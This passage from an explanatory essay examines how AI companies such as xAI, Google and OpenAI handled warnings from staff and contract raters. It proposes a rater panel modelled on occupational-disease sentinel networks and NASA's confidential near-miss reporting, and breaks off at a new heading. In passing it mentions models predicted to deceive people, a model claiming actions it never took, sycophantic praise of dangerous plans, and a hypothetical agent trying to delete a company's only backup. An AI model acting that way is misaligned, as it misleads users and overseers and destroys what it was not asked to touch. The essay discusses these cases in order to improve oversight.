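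In December, xAI merged its image-editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could use them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

Neither xAI nor Musk has given a detailed public answer to the claim that staff had warned them. xAI sent CNN an automated email reading "Legacy Media Lies", and neither it nor Musk answered the Post's questions. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors, that Grok refuses illegal requests, and that xAI immediately fixes the problem when hostile prompts get past those refusals. X said it removes illegal content and suspends the accounts responsible. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had prompted Grok to write a widely shared apology,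 so it was not a company statement.

One warning did get a public reply on 1 January, when an xAI employee thanked an X user for "flagging" the risk to children and said the team was looking into tighter safeguards. The company then limited image generation to paying accounts. In mid-January it announced technical measures to stop Grok editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, as Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people without their consent after these changes, according to OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026).

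By then regulators were involved. Branch (2026) notes in *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* that California's attorney general, Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations, and that French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February.

The sources for the warnings are mostly anonymous, and the warnings themselves have not been published. But two news organisations reported internal concerns, and the warning described to the Post named the tool, the kind of image and the legal risk. It was much clearer than "slightly off", but no more effective. The obstacle was Musk, the head of the company, who wanted fewer restrictions and was pressing staff to increase the time people spent with Grok.

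### Google's raters

Google received early warnings about its chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, first from its own staff and then from contract raters. In early 2023, the company asked employees to try Bard before its public release. One called it a "pathological liar", and others said it gave dangerous advice on landing a plane and scuba diving, according to InsideHook's *Google Employees Called AI Chatbot Bard a “Pathological Liar”*. Some urged Google not to release it. Tech.co's *Google Reportedly Overruled a Risk Assessment to Launch Bard AI* adds that the company overruled a risk assessment in March. Both articles rely on a Bloomberg investigation, which drew on internal documents and 18 current and former employees. The investigation also found staff who took a different view.

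In May 2023, Ed Stackhouse, a contract rater at the vendor Appen who had rated Google's results for ten years, wrote to the US Congress that the pace of work would make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. Stackhouse (2023) later explained in *Statement from Ed Stackhouse, Google rater, AI worker* that raters often had two or three minutes for a task that took ten to check properly. An automated system could lock them out of paid work if they were too slow or handed back too many tasks for lack of time.

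Stackhouse reported a failure in how answers were checked, which is at least as useful to know about as any single bad answer. The ratings would not have revealed it, because a rater who runs out of time still submits a score that looks like any other. He said he went to Congress because Google refused to meet with the raters to discuss their conditions or the quality of the product.

Appen dismissed Stackhouse and several other raters on 31 May. Alphabet Workers Union's *Workers Behind Google Search & Bard Results Illegally Fired for Speaking Out* (2023) says an email gave "business conditions" as the reason, but one of the dismissed raters said the firm was eagerly hiring at the time. On 14 June the union filed charges against Google and Appen, as joint employers, with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such disputes.

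Nine days later, Appen told the raters they would get their jobs back with back pay, according to the Alphabet Workers Union's *Huge Win for Google Workers Union* (2023). The settlement came before the board could rule on whether the dismissals were retaliation, and the published details come from the union. That September, Stackhouse said the threat of dismissal was "always there".

In January 2024, Google told Appen that it was ending all its contracts with the company from 19 March. Alphabet Workers Union's *Appen Contractors Speak Out Against Contract Cancellation* (2024) put the number of affected workers at two thousand or more. There is no evidence that the letter contributed to this decision. Still, a rater thinking of speaking up could see that Google could end the work of everyone at a vendor with two months' notice.

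Much of the work continued at GlobalLogic. The Guardian interviewed ten of its current and former workers in September 2025. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces the article in full. One rater said her time limit had fallen from 30 minutes a task to 15, and that she had begun to doubt the quality of her work. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer who joined in 2024, said a supervisor told her to "just get the numbers done".

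The best-known failure in the article is AI Overviews, the summaries that Google began placing above its search results in May 2024. Within weeks, they had included advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. A rater who had worked on the model said he and his colleagues "weren't really that surprised", because they had seen a lot of strange output that never reached the public. He remembered a burst of attention to quality afterwards, while Google was upset about the publicity.

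His remark is evidence that raters knew the model could produce nonsense, but much weaker evidence that they could have warned Google about this particular failure. He was speaking more than a year later, and didn't claim to have predicted it or to have told anyone. Google presumably knew that its model made mistakes, so a useful warning needed to be more specific, for example that the summaries repeated jokes from web pages as advice.

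Rachael Sawyer, another GlobalLogic rater, noticed that the rules changed early in 2025. The model could now repeat a racial slur if the user had typed it first, which had been unacceptable the year before. New guidelines in April confirmed this. Google told the Guardian that its hate speech policy hadn't changed, but in December 2024 it had added an exception for cases where the public benefit outweighs the harm, such as art or education. Sawyer had correctly spotted a difference, but she had no way to tell whether it was a mistake or a decision, which an engineer with access to the policy could have told her.

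When two raters at GlobalLogic gave the same answer different ratings, they had to meet and agree on one. A rater told the Guardian that in practice the more domineering person bullied the other into changing their rating. An unusual observation could be dropped at that meeting before anyone at Google saw it.

Raters who organised colleagues faced other risks. The Nation (2025) reports that GlobalLogic fired Levario, a prominent union organiser, that February amid conflicts over the campaign. *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (Eidelson, 2025) describes a complaint alleging that Hitachi, GlobalLogic's parent company, illegally restricted conversations about pay and fired a worker for starting them. Those disputes were about pay and conditions, but people who think they could be fired for discussing wages will probably also hesitate to criticise the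 client's product.

### Which warnings become public

The most prominent warnings of 2026 again came from company staff. In November, at least 24 sources at OpenAI and Anthropic told the news site Axios that researchers couldn't control their most advanced models, and some said executives were out of touch with the risks. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to ‘Trick Us’* (2026) quotes one researcher predicting that models smarter than people will be able to deceive them. Anthropic replied that keeping a model from the public while continuing to develop it "doesn't make it safe". It is too early to tell whether these were successful warnings or false alarms, and they concern the direction of the technology more than any specific, identifiable fault.

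Outsiders sometimes can't find out whether anyone warned a company about a problem. After Anthropic disclosed three security incidents from a review of 141,006 runs, US Rep. Casar's office asked whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk. In a follow-up letter, the office listed this among the questions it said Anthropic had not fully answered.

Each of these cases became known because the failure was public and embarrassing, the company chose to write about it, or workers with a grievance spoke to a union or a reporter. Twelve of the more than 30 workers who spoke to Business Insider said they had seen explicit material, but this doesn't show what share of xAI's annotators saw it, because people who talk to reporters are not a random sample.

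Two large groups of warnings are missing from the record because they leave nothing to write about: problems that an annotator reported and an engineer quickly fixed, and testers' objections to models that turned out to be fine. The record may therefore understate how responsive companies are and overstate how reliable the people giving warnings are.

Some people also notice a problem and don't mention it. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers kept safety concerns to themselves for fear of damaging their reputation.

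The lack of data on false alarms matters most for judging OpenAI's decision on GPT-4o. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers object to 80% of the faulty updates. If they also object to 10% of the sound ones, an update they object to has a 47% chance of being faulty, which is a strong reason to delay it. If they object to half of the sound ones, the chance is only 15%. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but it hasn't published how many of them felt slightly off to someone.

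## Sentinel surveillance of occupational disease, and a rater panel built on it

OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers' doubts about a model were justified. Health agencies face a similar problem when a doctor reports that a patient's job may have made the patient ill, because one report could be a coincidence or the first sign of a dangerous workplace. Since the 1980s, agencies in the US and Britain have supported networks in which doctors know in advance what to report and someone collects and studies the reports.

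### A single case as a warning

*Sentinel Health Events (Occupational)* (Rutstein, Mullan and colleagues, 1984; first published 1983) defined a sentinel health event as a preventable disease, disability or untimely death that warns that medical care may need to improve. A case of polio is one, because vaccination should have prevented it. A single case justifies asking why it happened and looking for a cause that someone can fix. The method was in use before it had this name. In the 1930s, obstetricians in New York City reviewed the facts of every maternal death, and maternal mortality there fell rapidly afterwards.

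Rutstein and colleagues applied the idea to occupational disease. They listed 50 conditions that the scientific literature had already linked to a harmful agent, an industry and an occupation. Some, such as the lung diseases that miners get from dust, rarely occur without exposure at work. Others, such as lung cancer, count only if the patient's job history fits. They put conditions with too little evidence on a holding list for later review.

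Doctors needed such a list because they were missing cases. Rutstein and colleagues cite an exercise in which 67 physicians on a week-long lung pathology course examined a straightforward case of asbestosis under the microscope. Only six made the diagnosis, though more than half of the group were certified pathologists. For "mystery" cases of diseases unrelated to work, the success rate was 75% to 80%. If trained physicians missed asbestosis with the evidence in front of them, we can hardly expect annotators to do better with a failure they have never heard of.

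### How SENSOR worked

Many US states already required doctors to report occupational disease, but the laws often covered any such disease, doctors got little guidance, and most states had few staff to act on the reports. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, proposed an alternative in *SENSOR* (1987), short for Sentinel Event Notification System for Occupational Risks, and soon funded projects in ten states. NIOSH's deputy director, Edward Baker, and his colleagues described the design in the American Journal of Public Health's *Surveillance in Occupational Health and Safety* (1989).

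Each state chose a group of doctors, clinics or laboratories and gave them a short list of conditions to report. NIOSH suggested six: silicosis (a lung disease caused by breathing silica dust), occupational asthma, pesticide poisoning, lead poisoning, carpal tunnel syndrome and noise-induced hearing loss. No state started with more than two conditions.

NIOSH wanted conditions that mattered to public health, that a doctor could reliably attribute to work, and that tended to be missing from other records. It preferred illnesses with a known means of prevention and illnesses that appear soon after exposure, because the hazard is then more likely to still be present.

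Doctors got a loose guideline and were encouraged to report any case they suspected. Officials at the state's surveillance centre, usually part of the health department, applied a stricter case definition when they counted cases and decided which to pursue. For carpal tunnel syndrome, they required suitable symptoms, a physical examination or nerve test that supported the diagnosis, and a job with a known risk such as repetitive hand movements. A doctor who knew only about the symptoms could still send a report, and the centre would ask for the other details.

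The centre could then act on a confirmed case at three levels. Officials contacted the patient and offered help to improve their health or slow the disease. They screened co-workers, who might have the same illness at an earlier, reversible stage. They looked for the cause at the workplace and recommended changes, or asked another agency to do so. Baker called this response the heart of SENSOR. The centre was also supposed to send summaries to the doctors who had reported cases.

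### Counting cases and investigating them

Asthma surveillance in one US state showed that metalworking fluids and isocyanates, which are chemicals in some paints and foams, were important causes. Britain has silicosis figures covering a longer period. Its Health and Occupation Research network (THOR) dates from 1989 and includes the SWORD scheme, in which chest physicians report lung disease that they believe work has caused or made worse.

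*The Health and Occupation Research Network* (Van Tongeren, 2025) reports 203 silicosis cases for 1996 to 2017, about 9 a year, and 112 for 2018 to 2024, about 16 a year. The patients' average age fell from 61.4 to 55.5. Some were under 35, including people who make kitchen worktops, often from engineered stone that can be more than 90% silica.

These figures don't show how much more common silicosis has become, because part of the recent increase among worktop makers came from doctors encouraging patients' colleagues to get examined. A warning system should lead to such examinations, but they can raise the count even when the disease hasn't become more common.

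The National Academies' *A Smarter National Surveillance System for Occupational Safety and Health* (2018) found that the US still had no single, comprehensive system for tracking work-related illness and injury. According to the report, federal statisticians count about 5,000 fatal work injuries a year and confirm each one with at least two independent documents. But confidentiality rules restrict these records to statistical use, so health officials can't use them to protect other people at the same workplace.

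A separate programme investigates only about 100 deaths a year, in seven states. Its work in Michigan led to a nationwide alert about methylene chloride, a solvent that workers use to refinish bathtubs. In Kentucky, its investigation of one mechanic's death led to the redesign of an accelerator pedal.

In a 1981 paper that van Tongeren quotes, MacDonald and Harrington wrote that, as far as they knew, routine statistics had never led to the discovery of a new occupational disease. Detection had often, perhaps usually, depended on an observant doctor. This gives an AI company a reason to keep the full output, the model version and a way to contact the rater with every report, as well as a category it can count.

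### Volunteers, empty returns and fatigue

THOR's reporters are volunteers. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), examined their data in 2015. Its *Background Quality Report* found that about 66% of eligible chest physicians had agreed to take part and about 80% of those responded in their assigned month, or roughly half of all eligible physicians. Those who respond are not a random sample, and they see only patients whose illness is serious enough for a referral.

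A few of them report every month, while the rest report for one randomly chosen month a year. THOR multiplies the second group's cases by 12 to estimate an annual total. In 2024, SWORD had 31 monthly reporters and 308 one-month reporters, who together reported 221 cases, for an estimated total of 475. If $m$ is the number of cases from monthly reporters and $s$ the number from the others, then:

$$m+s=221 \qquad m+12s=475$$

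This gives about 198 cases from the 31 monthly reporters and 23 from the other 308. Per month of reporting, each monthly reporter sent in about seven times as many cases as each of the others, presumably because many of the monthly reporters specialise in work-related disease. An agency needs a broad group like the 308 to measure how common a disease is, but will probably learn more from the 31 if it wants to hear about a new disease early.

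Early warning networks can be fairly small. *The Sentiworld project* (Meci, Du Breuil and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 48 sentinel networks of general practitioners, nearly all of which track flu. The median network had 140 doctors, and the median share of local general practitioners taking part was 2.5%. Thirty-five networks sent in data weekly, and 14 paid their doctors.

THOR asks doctors who have seen no cases in a given month to reply "I have nothing to report", so that it can distinguish them from doctors who have stopped taking part. Carder, Hussey and colleagues (2017), in *The Health and Occupation Research Network*, suspect that some of these replies are false. Reporting a case takes two to five minutes, and a busy doctor can save that time by claiming to have none.

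According to HSE, the researchers who run THOR found that empty returns become more common the longer a doctor has been a member. This reporter fatigue makes disease seem to decline faster than it does. Correcting for it reduced the estimated annual fall from 3.8% to 3.4% for skin disease and from 3.2% to 2.7% for lung disease. *Improving trends estimates for specific work-related ill-health conditions* (Gittins, Carder and colleagues, 2023) estimated how likely each empty return was to be false and weighted the data accordingly, which reduced the estimated annual fall in skin disease from 3.7% to 3.2%.

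Most of the decline remains after these corrections, so fatigue is a modest problem for THOR. It could be a bigger problem for raters who report every week. *Methods for determining disease burden and calibrating national surveillance data* describes a common pattern in studies where people record their own symptoms. Reports are highest in the first weeks, when taking part has made people more aware of their health, and then decline as people tire of reporting. A company that set up a panel just before a launch could mistake the same decline for an improvement in the model.

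People may also lose interest when a threat seems less serious. *Evaluating Syndromic surveillance systems at institutions of higher education (IHEs)* suggests this may explain some of the patterns in flu reports at two universities in 2009, after the new strain proved milder than feared.

Changing the form can have a similar effect. When THOR's skin disease scheme replaced its paper cards with electronic reporting in 2011, both responses and reported cases fell. Both recovered after it brought the cards back in 2012. A company would therefore be wise not to redesign its reporting form in the week it introduces a new model.

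To keep doctors interested, THOR sends them quarterly and annual reports and lets them request a search of the database when they suspect a pattern. The University of Manchester, which runs THOR, also offers to publish research with them. Dermatologists in the network have used its data to study reactions to acrylates, rubber chemicals and certain preservatives. An annotator with similar access could quickly find out whether anyone else had noticed goblins in a model's output.

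### Judging a surveillance system

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends judging a surveillance system on ten attributes. Three are especially important for early warning:

- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system detects.
- Predictive value positive is the share of reported cases that are real.
- Timeliness is how quickly information moves from one step to the next.

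The other seven are simplicity, flexibility, acceptability to the people involved, stability, data quality, representativeness and usefulness.

*Evaluating Oregon's occupational public health surveillance system* (Yang, Weston and colleagues, 2020) applied all ten to a state programme that tracks 24 indicators of workplace health and safety. The evaluators scored three of the programme's main data sources from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.3 for predictive value and 3.6 for sensitivity. These scores are the evaluators' ratings, since measuring either as a percentage would have required separate studies. The people involved rated their willingness to cooperate at 4.8 out of 5.

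Even so, the evaluators judged the system "not useful". Its figures came out two to three years after the events and described the state as a whole, so they were little help in deciding where to act. The programme's staff were unsure how anyone could use them for prevention. An AI company could have the same problem if accurate reports reached an engineer only after the next model was in training.

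The source with the best sensitivity score was a register of lead levels in adults' blood. Workers exposed to lead must have blood tests, so the register doesn't depend on a doctor becoming suspicious. Its staff also follow up cases. An AI company could similarly have raters check a fixed set of the model's answers, whether or not anyone has complained.

### A standing panel of raters

Carder and colleagues point out that health risks often appear first at work, where exposure can be many times higher than elsewhere. Raters are in a similar position, because they read far more of a model's output than most users do and may see it before release. No one seems to have published a trial of a rater panel modelled on these networks, so the evidence for the following design comes from medicine and the numbers are illustrative.

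A company could recruit 60 experienced raters and pay each of them for three hours a week, separately from their normal tasks. At $50 an hour, this would cost $9,000 a week, or $54,000 over six weeks, which is about a tenth of the $500,000 data contract in Lambert's example. The panel would get every new version of the model before the public did.

Fifteen members could stay all year, like THOR's monthly reporters. The other 45 could serve for three months each, with 15 replaced every month. The panel would then always have people who remember earlier versions, and its average experience would stay about the same. THOR's figures suggest that a few people may find most of the problems, so the company should be careful about rotating out its best observers.

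**The fixed set.** Members would spend the first hour on answers to 600 prompts that stay the same from version to version. The old and new models would each answer every prompt, and each member would read 20 of the 1,200 answers without knowing which model wrote them. This provides a denominator, the number of answers in which a failure could have appeared. Twelve flags are hard to interpret alone, but 12 in 600 answers from the new model and 3 in 600 from the old one suggest that the problem has become more common. The same people read both sets in the same hour, so fatigue should reduce both counts by about the same proportion. The company would have to keep the prompts out of its training data, because otherwise the model could improve on them without improving elsewhere.

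A week without flags is weak reassurance. If a failure appears in a share $p$ of answers, the chance that it is absent from all $n$ answers checked is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for $p$ of about $3/n$, which is 0.5% for 600 answers. That assumes raters recognise every instance. If they recognise 39%, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study did with silent defects, the limit rises to about 1.3%. A chatbot that gives 10 million answers a day could therefore produce the failure more than 100,000 times a day without any flags from the fixed set.

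**Free observation.** Members would spend the other two hours using the new model however they liked, preferably on subjects they know well. The company would tell them which version they were using and what it had changed. They would also have a short list of events to watch for. As in SENSOR, each event would have a loose description for the rater and a stricter definition for the company.

| Event | What the rater reports | What the company counts | Where to look next |
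|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming an action it didn't take | The model says it searched, tested or sent something, and the rater doubts it | The log contains no such action | Other tasks with the same tool |
| Encouraging a bad plan | The model praises an idea that the rater thinks is foolish or dangerous | The answer breaks a written rule on flattery or safety | The same plan in other words, put to both versions |
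| Sexual or violent content nobody asked for | Any such content after an innocent prompt | A second reader agrees after seeing the prompt | More answers to that prompt, then to similar ones |
| An odd habit | A word or phrase the rater has noticed three times in a week | It is at least twice as common as in the old version | Counts by subject and personality setting |
| Something else | Anything that seems new or wrong | Nothing yet, so it joins a holding list | Similar reports from other weeks |

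**The weekly return.** Every member would submit a return each week, giving the number of answers they had read and either a report or "nothing to report". The pay would be the same either way. The company could also put a known failure into a few members' reading each week. If one of them then submitted "nothing to report", that rater had either missed the failure or not bothered to report it. Doctors' networks have no easy equivalent, because nobody can arrange for a doctor to see a real case of silicosis. Members should be able to search one another's reports, but only after filing their own, so that when several people describe the same problem, they have noticed it independently.

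Weekly reports would be too slow for some problems. OpenAI finished rolling out the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in two days, so panel members would also need a way to report serious events immediately.

**Follow-up.** The returns would go to two or three people at the AI company with access to its logs and training records. They would acknowledge each report, apply the stricter definition and then investigate further, as SENSOR's officials did. They would run the same prompt 100 times to see how often the failure recurs, which corresponds to contacting the patient. They would try related prompts, other languages and earlier versions of the model, which corresponds to screening co-workers. They would also examine the training data and rewards, the equivalent of inspecting the workplace.

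OpenAI's staff traced the goblin habit to its cause in much the same way. This kind of search is much easier with a model than with people, because an engineer can generate thousands of related answers in an afternoon, while health officials have to persuade a patient's colleagues to have their lungs examined.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A new model failure has no agreed definition, unlike silicosis, which had one long before SENSOR began. Baker and his colleagues acknowledged in the American Journal of Public Health that finding new causes of illness was only a secondary role for their system. They hoped it would happen through the informal contacts that develop between doctors and health officials. A rater panel would have to rely on its free hours and "something else" category to find new failures, and these are the parts of the panel with the least evidence behind them.

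Doctors also share more of a common standard than raters do. Carder and colleagues cite studies in which different kinds of specialist, given the same information, showed no systematic difference in how they diagnosed work-related asthma or mental illness. In OpenAI's 2019 experiment, labelers and researchers usually disagreed about the best summary, though choosing a summary depends more on taste than diagnosing asthma does.

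Before researchers knew what caused toxic shock syndrome, they defined it narrowly by the signs that nearly all severe cases shared, and used that definition to select cases for study. When several raters describe similar problems, a company could likewise draft a provisional definition from the clearest examples and ask the whole panel to watch for matching answers the following week. A definition drawn from the worst cases will miss milder ones, so raters should remain free to report answers that don't quite fit.

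The reporters' interests differ too. A chest physician reporting to THOR usually has no stake in the company where the patient fell ill, whereas raters report on the product of a client that pays for their work and that their employer wants to keep. Fear of losing their jobs discourages workers from reporting their own illnesses, according to *Global reporting and underreporting of occupational diseases*, a 2026 review, and one study it covers found this concern among subcontracted workers in particular.

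Sending returns straight to the AI company would keep the vendor from filtering them, but a panel of 60 people offers little anonymity. If a report concerns an obscure point of tax law and the panel has only one tax lawyer, leaving out the name won't hide who wrote it.

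## Confidential near-miss reporting, and a version for model failures

A rater on a small panel can't easily stay anonymous to the company that reads the panel's reports. American pilots had a similar problem in the 1970s, because the agency that wanted to hear about their mistakes could also suspend their licences. The agency dealt with this by having NASA collect the reports, which it has done since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), where pilots can describe their errors and near misses.

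### Why the regulator handed its scheme to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to the NASA paper *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, the crew reported the incident through United's new internal reporting programme and the company warned its other pilots, but it had no way to warn pilots at TWA.

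In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a national programme to share such warnings. Most aviation groups opposed it. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces their distrust partly to an earlier FAA study of midair near collisions. People who had supplied information for that study believed the agency had manipulated some of it and left some out.

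The FAA then asked NASA to design and run the system. NASA already studied human error in flying and had no power to punish pilots. The FAA offered anonymity and immunity to people who filed reports, and agreed to keep airline names and aircraft makes and models out of the database. The main organisations of pilots, controllers and aircraft owners then recommended the system to their members.

Its designers expected 2,000 reports a year and got more than 5,000. In the first quarter, NASA received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards, according to Billings, one of the system's founders. The FAA and others replied to 108 of these alerts and were taking action on 70.

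### One report, from form to database

NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) includes a pilot's account of flying a drone over a restricted area in October 2025. The pilot had opened an app to check for restrictions, but the app had shut down and its link to the FAA's website led to an error page. The chart the pilot used instead didn't show the restricted area. Later that day, three police officers came to ask about the flight.

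The form for such a report has a detachable strip for the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, group it with any others about the same event, and decide whether it needs a full analysis. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, so they can recognise a hazard that the reporter has described badly.

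An analyst can phone the reporter to fill in gaps, as one did with the drone pilot. In 1979 about 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. Staff remove names, companies and exact times from the report, and eventually destroy the original. The public record of the drone flight gives the airport as "ZZZ" and the date only as October 2025.

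If a report describes a hazard that someone could fix, NASA sends an alert to whoever is responsible. After an alert in 2023 about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, an airport representative promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. After an alert about procedures at Charlotte airport, the airport concluded instead that a controller had given a crew the wrong instructions.

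NASA can't order anyone to make a change. Its analysts also can't question other witnesses to check a report, as the system's director at the time explained in a paper on its design (Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*). An alert therefore starts an investigation by someone else. Reynard also thought people would stop reporting if they saw no results, so each reporter got a thank-you letter, the latest safety newsletter and two blank forms for future reports.

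### What the immunity covers

Reporters have two kinds of protection. Under "use immunity", the FAA can't use someone's report to punish them. Under "transactional immunity", it also waives the penalty for a violation it learned about from another source. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the conditions for this waiver. The FAA may still find that a person broke the rules, but it won't fine them or suspend their licence if:

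1. the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
2. it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person lacks the qualifications or competence to do the job;
3. the FAA has not found them in violation in the five years before the event; and
4. they can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

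Reports of crimes and accidents are not confidential either. NASA sends both, with names, to the FAA, and also sends crime reports to the Justice Department and accident reports to accident investigators.

The waiver was once much broader, with one report protecting everyone involved in an incident. In 1979 the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending the waiver altogether. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. He also complained that at least one airline had given pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

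ASRS managers, who supported the waiver, checked about 3,300 FAA enquiries from 1978 and found a matching report for 175 of them, or about 5%. Congressman John Burton, another supporter, calculated that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA hadn't asked NASA within the 45 days allowed. Supporters and opponents eventually compromised by keeping the waiver, but only for the person who files the report.

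Bond's plan would have kept reports anonymous, but the president of the airline pilots' union said nobody would report an incident and then let the FAA build a case against them. Eisenbraun thinks this was a misunderstanding, because the FAA would never have seen the report. But people decide whether to report based on what they believe will happen to them, so a protection they misunderstand or distrust may do little to encourage reporting.

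Reynard considered use immunity essential but thought a system might work without the waiver. Annotators probably also need use immunity more, since most of their flags will be about a model's mistakes. The waiver would help an annotator who realises that an answer they approved days earlier was dangerous.

### Why the counts are not rates

As of August, ASRS had received an average of 11,000 reports a month in 2025, according to the trade publication AIN (2025). NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) puts the total since 1976 at more than 2.3 million. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 53% of the 8,846 reports in February 2026, and mechanics sent only 3%.

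NASA issued 36 alerts that month, or one for every 246 reports, compared with one for every 11 in the system's first three months. This may be partly because more people now file mainly for the immunity. Whatever the cause, anyone running a reporting system for annotators should expect to read many reports for each one that leads to an alert.

NASA warns users of its database that they can't infer from these reports how common a problem is. It gets several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, which could be more than half of all such events or a small fraction. Pilots in one region may also report more often than pilots in another because they know more about the system. NASA treats the number of reports as a minimum for the number of events, but this assumes that the reports are accurate, and its analysts don't verify them.

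Changes in the number of reports over time are just as hard to interpret. When reports to a smaller scheme for charter operators declined during 2025, the organisation running it suggested several reasons, including safer flying, the season and employees losing interest.

### Two railway schemes

NASA also runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS) for US railways, in partnership with the Federal Railroad Administration. Workers send their reports to NASA, which removes identifying details and passes them to a review team at the worker's own railway, so the reports reach people who know the workplace and can act on them. The team includes people from the union, management and the regulator, who look for causes and recommend changes.

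The regulator began piloting C3RS at a few railway sites in 2007. Its evaluators followed the sites for several years using interviews, surveys and the railways' own safety records. They reported fewer derailments at a pilot site and better relations between workers and managers. This evidence is useful because the evaluators could compare the same workplace before and after the program began. But the railways had volunteered, and a railway whose managers and unions are willing to cooperate on safety might have improved anyway.

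Britain's CIRAS is a closer match for annotation work because it takes reports from contractors' staff. It began in Scotland in 1996 and became a national scheme after the Ladbroke Grove train collision killed 31 people in 1999. An employee of a track maintenance firm can use it to report a danger on another company's site. CIRAS staff interview the reporter, write up the concern without identifying details, send it to the company responsible and pass the company's answer back to the reporter.

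To deliver that answer, CIRAS has to keep the reporter's contact details longer than NASA does. A scheme for annotators would also have to choose between deleting the details quickly, which protects the reporter better, and keeping them so that an engineer can ask a question two weeks later and the reporter can find out what happened.

### Do near misses predict accidents?

Near-miss reporting works best if near misses have the same causes as accidents. The two flights near Dulles fit this pattern, but investigators learned of the first only because the second crashed. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested the idea more systematically in 2004, using incidents on British railways. They sorted causes into 21 types and found that all but three appeared in similar proportions in near misses, events that caused damage, and events that injured or killed people.

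That supports studying near misses to find causes. It doesn't show that a fall in near misses will bring a similar fall in deaths, because a company can eliminate many minor events without reducing the few hazards that kill people.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), asked people to judge the manager of a space mission. People rated a manager whose mission escaped failure by luck more like one whose mission had succeeded than one whose mission had failed, although the manager's decisions were the same. In another experiment, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, suspect that plausible errors similarly become part of normal work in organisations that use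 AI before anyone sees them as hazards.

ASRS partly addresses this problem by having its analysts record what went wrong and, separately, what kept the event from becoming an accident. A reader who learns that a crew avoided a mountain only because the pilot happened to look up is less likely to conclude that the approach is safe.

It is hard to establish whether ASRS has made flying safer. NASA says it contributed to collision-avoidance equipment and to the 1981 rule against non-essential activity in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. But aircraft, instruments and air traffic control also improved, and after the TWA crash the FAA required airliners to carry devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. NASA opened ASRS to the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group. In 1979, the ASRS advisory committee asked whether the system had brought any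 safety benefits. Aviation groups named several, while the FAA's answers were mostly negative.

Recent figures are inconclusive. AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* reports an increase from nine to about 13 in the most serious cases of aircraft, vehicles or people being on a runway when they shouldn't be, which could easily be chance. More worryingly, the article quotes a finding by the US transport department's inspector general that the FAA has no integrated approach to analysing its data on these events, a problem that collecting more reports won't do much to fix.

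### What counts as a near miss for a model

For a model, a near miss is an event in which an output, an action or a planned update could plausibly have harmed someone, but a person, a safeguard or luck prevented the harm.

Suppose a rater compares two answers from a model and sees that both tell a parent to give a child ten times the correct dose of a medicine. The rater gives both answers low scores, and nobody follows the advice. If the company is about to release that version of the model, this is a near miss, because users could have received the same advice.

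An agent assigned to free disk space tries to delete a company's only backup. It is running in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can reach, and the sandbox blocks the command. But a customer might soon run the same agent without a sandbox.

If testers find that an update praises people's dangerous plans and the company postpones it, that is a near miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have been one if the company had acted on its testers' doubts, but it became an incident when the company released it.

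The definition of a near miss needs limits, or it would cover much of what annotators read. Early versions of a model produce many bad answers that no one would release, and red-teamers are paid to provoke harmful ones. A harmful answer should count if the version is in use or close to release and an ordinary user could plausibly get the same result. A failure of the training process should count at any stage. All the obscene text from OpenAI's 2019 sign flip would then count as one near miss, caused by the bug, instead of thousands.

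A near miss with a model is in one way more informative than one with a pilot, because every copy of a model version has the same weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A fault that appears in one rating task can therefore recur wherever the company runs that version. The British railway findings may not apply to models, though, because a model that miscalculates doses isn't necessarily more likely to deceive people. A company could fix hundreds of dosing errors without learning anything about deception.

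### An independent receiver

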